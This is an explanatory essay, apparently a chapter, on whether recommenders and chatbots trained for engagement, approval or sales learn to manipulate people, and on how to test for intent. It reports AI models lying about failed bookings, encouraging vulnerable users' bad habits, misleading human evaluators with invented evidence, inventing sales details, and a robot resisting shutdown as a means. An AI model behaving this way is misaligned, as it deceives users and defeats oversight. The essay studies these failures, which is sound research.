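A feed could polarise its users and gain from it without having learned a strategy for doing so. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) offers a simpler mechanism, supported by controlled experiments. People engage with content that suits them, the ranking promotes what they engage with, and the audience becomes more polarised.

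Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of user tampering suggests a test for telling a learned strategy from this kind of drift. Researchers would retrain the same recommender in a world where its recommendations have no effect on what users want. If it then made different recommendations, the original was exploiting its influence over users. This test is easy in a simulation but hard with real users, and outsiders can't run it without access to the system. Carroll and colleagues observe that Twitter published parts of its algorithm but withheld the trained weights, and that companies have little reason to help with research that could embarrass them. The published experiments therefore establish amplification and, on X, some lasting influence on users, but none of them shows that a feed learned to change people because doing so increased its reward.

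## Experiments with language models trained for approval, sales and votes

Outsiders can't retrain a social media feed, but they can train a small language model and compare its replies before and after training. The experimenters choose what to reward, and when real people would cost too much, they use a second language model to simulate them. The results therefore depend partly on these choices and partly on behaviour that training produced without their specifying it.

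### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Companies usually pay people to compare a chatbot's answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users cost nothing, and they reflect what keeps customers happy. To find out what a chatbot would learn from them, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and a strong wish to carry on with it.
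- In booking, a user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- In advice, a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time.
- In politics, a user asks a question that gives away their political views.

Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. Training then repeated four steps:

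1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations, giving one or two replies in each.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest go unused.
4. The optimiser makes the replies in the first group more probable and those in the second group less probable.

The optimiser was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas RLHF normally needs two answers to the same question. In early experiments, a simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, so the findings are probably not specific to Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

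At the start, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it learned harmful replies, which became more extreme as training went on. In booking, it learned several ways to avoid admitting that the tool had failed. It claimed the booking had gone through, or asked for more details as if it hadn't tried yet. Sometimes it talked the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the advice conversations it left out the drawbacks, and many more simulated users went ahead with the risky choice. In politics it agreed with even the most extreme views. In therapy conversations, it told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her workplace would be like taking out a temporary loan.

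The researchers set up many of the conditions that favoured manipulation. In the booking conversations, they made the tool fail every time and told the model playing the user that the user disliked errors. They also told the booking chatbot in its instructions that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. In the therapy conversations, they told the model playing a user with a spending problem that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending. In the advice conversations, users who took the risk had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

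Nobody told the chatbot to claim a booking that didn't exist, and its instructions forbade giving any ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search. The researchers supplied the incentive and the opportunity, and the chatbot learned during training to give false confirmations, stall and remark on the weather.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues built their users to be exploitable, but most real people who ask for help with gambling would presumably not reward a chatbot for cheering them on. The researchers acknowledged that this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, so they repeated the experiment with mixed populations, in which most users gave good ratings to honest advice and as few as 2% gave them to encouragement. The chatbot could read notes on each user, as a product with a memory function could, and the notes described susceptible users as gullible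 or too dependent on the chatbot.

After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users' bad habits and gave everyone else sound advice. When the researchers invented two users who differed only in their character traits, the chatbot gave them opposite advice.

The formula for the cancellation chatbot helps explain why 2% can be enough. It applies to each situation separately, so the best reply to a gullible user depends on how gullible users rate it and not on how many of them there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would lose

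0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84 points

on average by encouraging everybody, so training would suppress encouragement. A chatbot that can tell them apart gains 4 points with each susceptible user and loses nothing with the rest. A smaller minority slows the learning, because the chatbot meets fewer of them, but doesn't change what pays.

The word "gullible" might have made the targeting too easy. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues replaced it with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suspect that a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. They also gave both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could distinguish them only from the conversation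 itself. It then targeted users less accurately, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. They add that some weaknesses affect everyone. No user can see a tool fail in the background, and people often rate advice before they have lived with its consequences.

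This reply is sound but limited. Real users press the thumbs-up button rarely and for many reasons, but training follows averages, so noise alone wouldn't protect them. The risk depends on whether some identifiable group of real users rewards harmful responses on average, and experiments with simulated users can't settle that. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, although such platforms may also attract more vulnerable users. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users is closer to a test on the public.

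Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Harmful behaviour rose substantially in all three, even though the researchers spent less effort tuning the method than they had for Llama. All the models tested are small and old by the standards of 2026. The conversations were also very short. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about gradual manipulation like that by the simulated recommender that polarised its users.

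Standard tests often failed to detect this behaviour. Williams and colleagues used two tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In one, the model gets quiz questions along with the answer the user believes is correct. In the other, it gives feedback on something, such as a poem, that the user claims to like. They also used a toxicity test, in which the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were susceptible, its scores did not change.

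Standard tests probably miss the behaviour because they never present the cue that triggers it. Quiz questions, for example, don't come with notes describing the user as dependent on the chatbot. Yet the behaviour did spread beyond the situations in which the models had learned it, since the model trained on advice also lied about bookings. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores but did little for the therapy users. A builder who checked only user ratings and standard tests would have seen that the chatbot was more popular and found no sign of a problem.

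### Real people with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which real people judged the results. The researchers used an ordinary training method and did not instruct the model to mislead anyone.

Their design separates three measures: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the reward used in training, which is an automatic substitute for that person's judgement. The researchers suspected that training on the substitute would make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

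In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

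For the programming task, another model wrote solutions to difficult problems. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, out of an average of 34 per problem. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between human judges.

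35 experienced readers spent up to three minutes on each answer, and 10 students with programming experience spent up to ten minutes on each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, rewarded on similar arguments | Reading, rewarded on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
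| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary gives as percentages but its table shows to be percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from one version failing on trickier questions.

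In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Reduced effort doesn't explain the decline, since the programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than before.

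The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence was plausible, including convincing statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

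Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In the reading task, the experimenters based the reward on little beyond ordinary human judgements. In the programming task they shaped it more, by choosing to reward programs for passing two easy tests. A model that learns to pass easy tests has therefore learned exactly what was rewarded. The reward had no term for readability, so the tangled code may be a side effect, unless writing tangled code helps a model pass easy tests.

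No evaluator took part in the training itself. In a causal influence diagram of the training, the arrow runs directly from the model's answer to an automatic score, so strictly speaking the model had an incentive to exploit the score, not to mislead the evaluators. It misled them anyway because the score reproduced their habits of judging. A builder could therefore end up with a system that misleads people even if no person's reaction entered the reward directly.

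Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended" sophistry because the developers didn't intend it. The term doesn't settle whether the trained model intended it, although a detector that worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model was little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues trained.

The models were small, the tasks were narrow, and the evaluators would no doubt have caught more errors with much more time. But people who rate chatbots are often in a hurry too. Wen and colleagues observe that companies use ratings from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each comparison. They also warn that developers who check a few examples by hand can be fooled in the same way.

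### Simulated customers, voters and followers

Competing with other shops' chatbots could make a shop's chatbot less truthful than a rating scale would. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this idea with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

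For every product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. The model then learned to imitate the message most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the two messages. Each simulated person had a short biography, but they were not a representative sample of the public. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

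The experimenters instructed the models to write persuasively without being dishonest. Sales pitches had to be faithful to the product description, speeches to the biography, and posts to the facts.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model's pitches were chosen over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases in rates that were mostly low to begin with.

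The first two pairs also combine different training runs. The 6.3% comes from Llama trained on winning pitches alone, and the 14.0% from Llama trained with text feedback. The 4.9% comes from Llama, whereas the 22.3% comes from Qwen. Matching each harm with the gain from its own run gives this:

| Run | Choices won against the untrained model | What was counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
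| Sales: Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: Qwen, winners only | 52.4% | Speeches with invented figures | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Social media: Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Posts with invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Posts with invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou evaluated each model on 1,024 items, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches. They had GPT-4o check every pitch for deception three times. It flagged 1.76% of the untrained Llama's pitches in one run and 2.54% in the other two. That gap is larger than the one between the untrained and trained models, so the rise could easily be noise. The evidence is stronger for a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and place instead of by biography. With that audience,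 the deceptive share of Llama's pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6% after training, and all three runs showed an increase.

Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, and all three checks gave almost the same result, so the 188.6% increase is not noise of that kind. But "disinformation" is a strong word for these posts, because the check flagged any number that wasn't in the source article, whether or not it was false or harmful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. The rise also depends on the model, since Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

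Populist language, such as promises to fight for the people, increased most consistently, rising in both models, with both training methods and for both audiences. Qwen's rate, for example, went from 26.7% to 30.0% of speeches. El and Zou treat such language as a harm because it can oversimplify issues and set groups against each other, but they accept that it can also reflect what the public really feels. Invented figures in speeches did not increase on average with the second audience.

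They also asked 38 real people to choose between pitches written by Llama before and after training. The people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulated customers' tastes resembled those of real people, but it doesn't show that the real people preferred the trained model's pitches because they were deceptive.

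Deception can explain only a little of the gain in sales. The check flagged 2.6% of the pitches. If those pitches had won every choice they were in, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to an even split, but the actual gain was 5.9. Unless the check missed most of the deception, the trained model must have won mainly by writing pitches that people liked better for other reasons.

One possibility is that training rewarded specific details, some of which were invented. For a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the model trained with text feedback praised its soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check the details, and the model wasn't penalised for inventing them. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers who know better might punish fabrication.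 Even so, the effects were mostly small, but the experiment shows that models don't reliably follow an instruction to be truthful when training rewards something else.

### Telling the model to do it

Several experiments from 2026 change a model's instructions without retraining it. The largest, a study of covert goals by Akbulut and colleagues, distinguishes manipulation the researchers told the model to use from manipulation it used without being told to. The study doesn't show how the model would have behaved without a goal, because the control group never talked to it.

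In that study, using more manipulative techniques didn't reliably change more minds. This is a reason for caution with El and Zou's figures too, since they count deceptive pitches and don't measure how many customers were deceived.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested models both with and without a secret company goal. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They asked each of 15 models for its advice 20 times, and kept a decision only if the model clearly favoured one option. Then they made the other option the company's secret goal. A model that recommends the refund without the goal and pushes the voucher with it must be responding to its instructions.

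When the instructions gave no goal, the nine open models in the study pushed the less favoured option in 13.9% of replies. This rose to 54.1% when the instructions said only that the objective was to get the customer to choose that option, and to 69.3% when the researchers promised the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. One of the 15 models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so models don't inevitably follow such instructions.

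Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models would exploit a customer's weakness without being told to. Some customers said money was extremely tight, while otherwise identical ones said it was no issue. The simple instruction made the open models more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know it. The models got their goal from the company's instructions, but they came up with "considering how tight things are right now" themselves as a reason to accept the smaller sum.

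Jiang and colleagues report that when Sabour and others gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective in an experiment, the odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

None of these instruction experiments can show what training for approval or sales does to a model, because they don't train it on either. The training experiments keep the instructions the same and change the model, so a difference between before and after must come from training. They vary in how much persuasion the instructions already called for. Williams and colleagues told the therapy chatbot to help its patient, and it learned to do the opposite for some patients, whereas El and Zou explicitly asked for persuasion. A fuller experiment would test one model before and after training for approval, both with and without a hidden goal. It could show whether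 training for approval also makes a model readier to manipulate when somebody asks it to.

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a pushy reply came from a company's secret goal or from the model's own tendencies. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to judge this from the conversation alone. When the company had told the assistant to hide the goal, the detectors scored 53%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Training them on examples of several kinds of instruction raised the score to 84%. This is useful for deciding which companies to investigate, but the detectors still make too many errors to prove that a particular company asked for a particular reply.

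## Telling intended behaviour from behaviour that was merely selected

Some orchids deceive bees without intending anything. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* describes how flowers of the Mediterranean genus *Ophrys* imitate the smell, look and feel of a female insect. When a male tries to mate with a flower, pollen sticks to his body, and he delivers it if another flower of the same species then fools him. Orchids have no brain to plan this with, and they have their scent because it fooled males in the past.

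Something similar happened to the cancellation chatbot, whose guilt-inducing replies became common because they had kept customers. In both cases, selection acted on something that already existed. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes, which are often the key chemicals in the imitation, in 18 of 20 species. They conclude that orchids made alkenes before any orchid used them to deceive. The chatbot likewise produced an occasional guilt trip, learned from human writing, before the company rewarded it for anything.

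### Function without intention

Philosophers use "function" for the purpose of a trait that nobody planned. *Functional explanation* summarises Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that the function of a thing is F if the thing is there because it does F, and F results from its being there. By this standard, the function of the scent is to attract males, and that of the guilt-inducing replies is to keep customers.

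Wright's definition also gives functions to things that plainly have none. Suppose a pebble props up a rock in a stream, and the rock keeps the pebble from washing away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, so propping up the rock would be its function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a historical definition, in which a proper function of an organ or instinct is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helps explain why they multiplied. The pebble has no function under this definition because it has no ancestors. Guilt-inducing replies have something like ancestors in the earlier replies that the optimiser made more common because they kept customers. A guilt trip that doesn't work on a particular customer still has the function of keeping her, because the definition depends on what those earlier replies did.

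Several AI researchers define deception without requiring intent, because they don't know how to establish it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows the term "functional deception" from the study of animals. The misleading signal must benefit the sender, which separates deception from error, but the sender need not believe or intend anything. *AI Deception* (2023) also doesn't require a goal of producing false beliefs, though it argues that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) still calls it an open question whether attributing intentions to language models is useful.

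*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) argues for a single philosophical account of deception in people and animals, on which something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation. This covers female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. It would also cover an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chatbot that has learned to leave out unwelcome facts because users prefer it that way.

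Two chatbots can use guilt trips because of the same history and still differ in a way that matters. One has a fixed habit of answering cancellation requests with guilt. The other chooses whatever words it predicts will keep the customer, and guilt happens to work. If customers became immune to guilt, the first would keep using it, while the second would try something else.

### Habits, goals and the intentional stance

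The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. He called this the intentional stance. It is the practical way to play against a chess computer, because nobody can follow all its calculations. An opponent who supposes that the computer wants to win and has noticed a threat to its queen can predict that it will move the queen. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

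Under the intentional stance, we would expect the cancellation chatbot to send guilt-inducing replies because it wants to keep customers. We would expect the same replies if we supposed, more simply, that it has a habit of answering cancellation requests that way. The two assumptions lead to different predictions only when a customer asks about cancelling but is certain to stay.

Another possibility is that the chatbot has a goal, but not the one its builder rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes between these two goals. It calls the objective used in training the base objective. If the trained system itself searches through possible actions for those that score well by some standard, that standard is its mesa-objective. Many products of optimisation have no mesa-objective. The paper's example is a bottle cap,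 which people designed to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't search for ways to do so.

Even a system that does search may have learned the wrong standard. Suppose that customers who apologised during a conversation nearly always stayed. Training might then produce a chatbot that aims for apologies, and its replies would look much like those of a chatbot that aims to keep customers. No one could tell which of the two the company had built just from knowing that it rewarded retention.

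### Defining intent

One of two earlier definitions of machine intent comes from Hal Ashton. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), he proposed in 2022 that an agent intends an outcome through an action if the outcome is its goal, it could have chosen not to act, and the action foreseeably caused the outcome. This definition works well when the goal is known, but people studying a trained system are usually trying to find out what its goal is.

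Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had proposed a more mathematical definition in 2018. As Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, summarise it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The agent intends to influence the matter in question.
- The outcome is possible under the agent's policy.
- No possible outcome would be better for the agent.

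The third condition causes problems, as in the case of a video recommender whose objective is to keep people watching. Its best possible result is a viewer who falls asleep with the app running, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends only the watching that happens while people are asleep, not the watching it gets by choosing a video that keeps them awake.

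Ward and colleagues base their own definition of intention on an agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The outcome was then the agent's reason for preferring the action it took.

One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance pays $20,000 and losing the garage costs Bob $5,000. Setting the fire then leaves him $15,000 better off than doing nothing.

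- If Bob were certain to get the insurance money without a fire, doing nothing would bring him $20,000. That is at least as good as the fire, so he intends to get the money.
- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, doing nothing would still bring Bob $0. That is worse than the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

In general terms, the test is whether

average reward from the chosen policy ≤ average reward from an alternative policy, with the outcome fixed as the chosen policy would have made it.

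This inequality holds for Bob and the insurance money (15,000 ≤ 20,000) but not for Bob and the car, where it would require 15,000 ≤ 0.

An agent can have several reasons for acting, so the definition allows a set of outcomes to be fixed together. Without a further condition, that set could include side effects. For example, fixing both the insurance money and the destruction of the car satisfies the inequality, even though fixing the money alone is enough. Ward and colleagues therefore add a minimality condition, which requires that no smaller part of the set satisfies the inequality by itself, so the destruction of the car is excluded.

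Sets are necessary because one reason may not be enough. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If these are worth 50, 40 and 30 to her and the donation costs her 60, donating leaves her 60 better off. Getting any one benefit without donating would be worth less than that, but getting any two would be worth at least 70. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes the test and can't be made smaller, so Alice intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend this because it belongs to no such pair.

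The definition has two other features that matter for AI. First, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, and to resist being switched off if somebody would otherwise stop it. Second, what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In a standard philosophical example used by Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

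Ward and colleagues deliberately limit intent to outcomes that the agent wants for their own sake or as a means. This leaves out side effects that the agent foresees, which Ashton's requirements for a definition include. For example, a person who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it murders the passengers, even if their deaths add nothing to the payout.

### Comedy, drama or addictive content

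Ward and colleagues' main example is a recommender that shows a user comedy, drama or addictive content. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the recommender can observe which. She watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive, and otherwise doesn't. The recommender receives a reward of 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

| Policy | If she prefers comedy | If she prefers drama | Average reward |
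|---|---|---|---|
| Match her preference | She watches | She watches | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | She watches | She watches | 1 |
| Always show comedy | She watches | She doesn't | 0.5 |

Suppose training has produced a recommender that always shows a user addictive content. We can test whether it intends her to watch by comparing this policy with always showing comedy. The addictive policy earns 1 and the comedy policy earns 0.5. If she were certain to watch anyway, the comedy policy would also earn 1. It would then do at least as well as the addictive policy (1 ≤ 1), so by this test the recommender intends her to watch.

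The minimality condition applies to situations as well as outcomes. A comedy lover would watch comedy without any guarantee, so a comparison with always showing comedy shows only that the recommender intends drama lovers to watch. A comparison with always showing drama shows that it intends comedy lovers to watch. If the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, the recommender doesn't intend her to "watch" then, because she would have done so whatever it showed. Limiting intent to particular situations avoids the odd result of the 2018 definition.

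The result also depends on which alternative the addictive policy is compared with. If the alternative is matching the user's preference, both policies earn 1 without any outcome being guaranteed, so no outcome is a reason for choosing one over the other. The recommender has a reason to show addictive content instead of content she would skip, but not instead of content she would like.

By the same calculation, a recommender that matches the user's preference also intends her to watch. Ward and colleagues call this policy "helpful" and the addictive one "manipulative", but both intend the same outcome. The addictive policy must therefore be manipulative because of how it gets her to watch.

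A causal diagram can rule out that a system intends an outcome, but can't establish that it does. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward, the same condition that Everitt and colleagues found for an instrumental control incentive. Where such a path exists, Ward and colleagues prove only that some policy would intend the outcome under some choice of numbers for the diagram. The cancellation chatbot's diagram rules out that the chatbot intends to spoil a customer's evening, but leaves open whether it intends to make her feel guilty.

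Incentive and intent can differ even when the diagram is the same, because the incentive concerns the best-scoring policy and intent concerns why the system follows the policy it actually has.

### Testing behaviour

The definition refers to how an agent sees the world, which is hard to read off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version. Researchers make the outcome certain, tell the system this or let it see it, and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome. Researchers don't need to know the system's reward to run this test.

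The behavioural test provably agrees with the original definition under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it finds the best policy after every change that researchers make to its situation. It must also choose the alternative policy when that policy and its current one are equally good. In practice, researchers must also be able to make enough changes, and they and the system must agree on what causes what.

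Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed a different test for recommenders, which is to retrain the recommender in a world where it can't change its users. That shows what the optimiser was responding to. Ward and colleagues' test keeps the trained system fixed and changes the situation it faces, which shows what the system itself is responding to. An orchid illustrates the difference. Over many generations without male bees, its scent would presumably lose its advantage, but a flower that a botanist is certain to pollinate by hand tomorrow still produces its scent today.

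The clearest case in Ward and colleagues' paper involves CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the character starts at the left end and the coin is always at the right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent ran past it to the end of the level. Even when they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept to its usual course. Getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin, even though its builders had rewarded it for doing so.

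Another agent was trained on levels with coins in many different places. It passes the test, because it went for the coin wherever the coin was and stopped heading for the right end of the level once the coin was in front of it. Both agents had the same reward, and on the standard levels both would have seemed to pursue coins equally. This is the gap that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about, between the training objective and the goal a system learns. The second agent also shows that varied training can close the gap, which may be good or bad. A chatbot trained on many kinds of customer, for example, might be more likely to learn the goal of keeping them.

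Strictly speaking, Ward and colleagues should have checked every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, since the first agent could have had several reasons at once. They concede that this isn't feasible.

### GPT-4 and the explosive

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They treated each prompt as a situation and counted a difference in the reply's meaning as a change of policy.

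A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended him to get medical help.

In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana himself, it agreed and stopped hinting, but when he suggested an apple, it continued. So GPT-4 intended him to say "banana" and did not intend him to say "apple". The apple case makes this a better experiment than the one about the ambulance, because it shows that naming a fruit isn't enough to stop the hints.

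The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after he had said "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, moved on to "banana". This matches the definition, which predicts that a system will stop pursuing a means once it has achieved it.

The test gave a wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence guaranteed that he would know how to make C-4, and GPT-4's behaviour changed. Applied naively, the test therefore implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

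Ward and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle, and the test would then be wrong. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

The first explanation seems more likely, but even the second gives little reason to think that GPT-4 wanted him to know how to make explosives. A system that wanted this would have no reason to start refusing once he knew. The sentence meant to guarantee an outcome also introduced the topic of explosives. A control could separate these two effects by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would have nothing to do with a guarantee.

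The same doubt applies to the ambulance, since its arrival also changes which advice is sensible. These dialogues are demonstrations. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a serious test would need many runs and many wordings.

### Telling the chatbot that the customer is staying

The cancellation chatbot is a good candidate for such a test. The tester would take many conversations in which a customer asks how cancelling works, and run each in two versions. In one, the chatbot's notes record that the customer has just paid for another year and can't get the money back. In the other, they record that her subscription ends this month. Her question and the rest of the notes are the same in both. A third version, the counterpart to the apple, would guarantee something irrelevant, such as a good rating that she has already promised the chatbot.

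Suppose the chatbot uses guilt on most customers whose subscriptions are ending but on hardly any who have paid, and that the promised rating makes no difference. Keeping the customer is then part of the reason for the guilt, in Ward and colleagues' sense. A company could no longer describe the guilt trips as a verbal habit unrelated to keeping customers.

The intent could still be fairly shallow. Training may have included customers who had already renewed, and every reply to them would have earned the same reward because they were staying anyway. When rewards are equal, the best policy under a drift penalty keeps each reply as common as it was in the starting model, so it would still guilt-trip these customers 1% of the time. The optimiser could therefore have taught the chatbot to use guilt on one kind of customer and not on the other, without the chatbot predicting who would leave.

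The test is more informative if the guarantee is new to the chatbot. The notes might record that the cancellation system is down for a month, or that the customer's employer pays for the subscription and has refused to end it. If a chatbot stops using guilt in all these cases, that is hard to explain unless it keeps track of whether the customer will stay. Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged only the users its notes described as gullible, but this is weaker evidence because nobody guaranteed the outcome and checked whether the encouragement stopped.

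Now suppose that the guilt continues with customers who are certain to stay. The simplest explanation is that the behaviour was merely selected, as with the first CoinRun agent. But there are others:

- The chatbot may not have believed or understood the note. Asking it to predict whether the customer will stay would help to check this.
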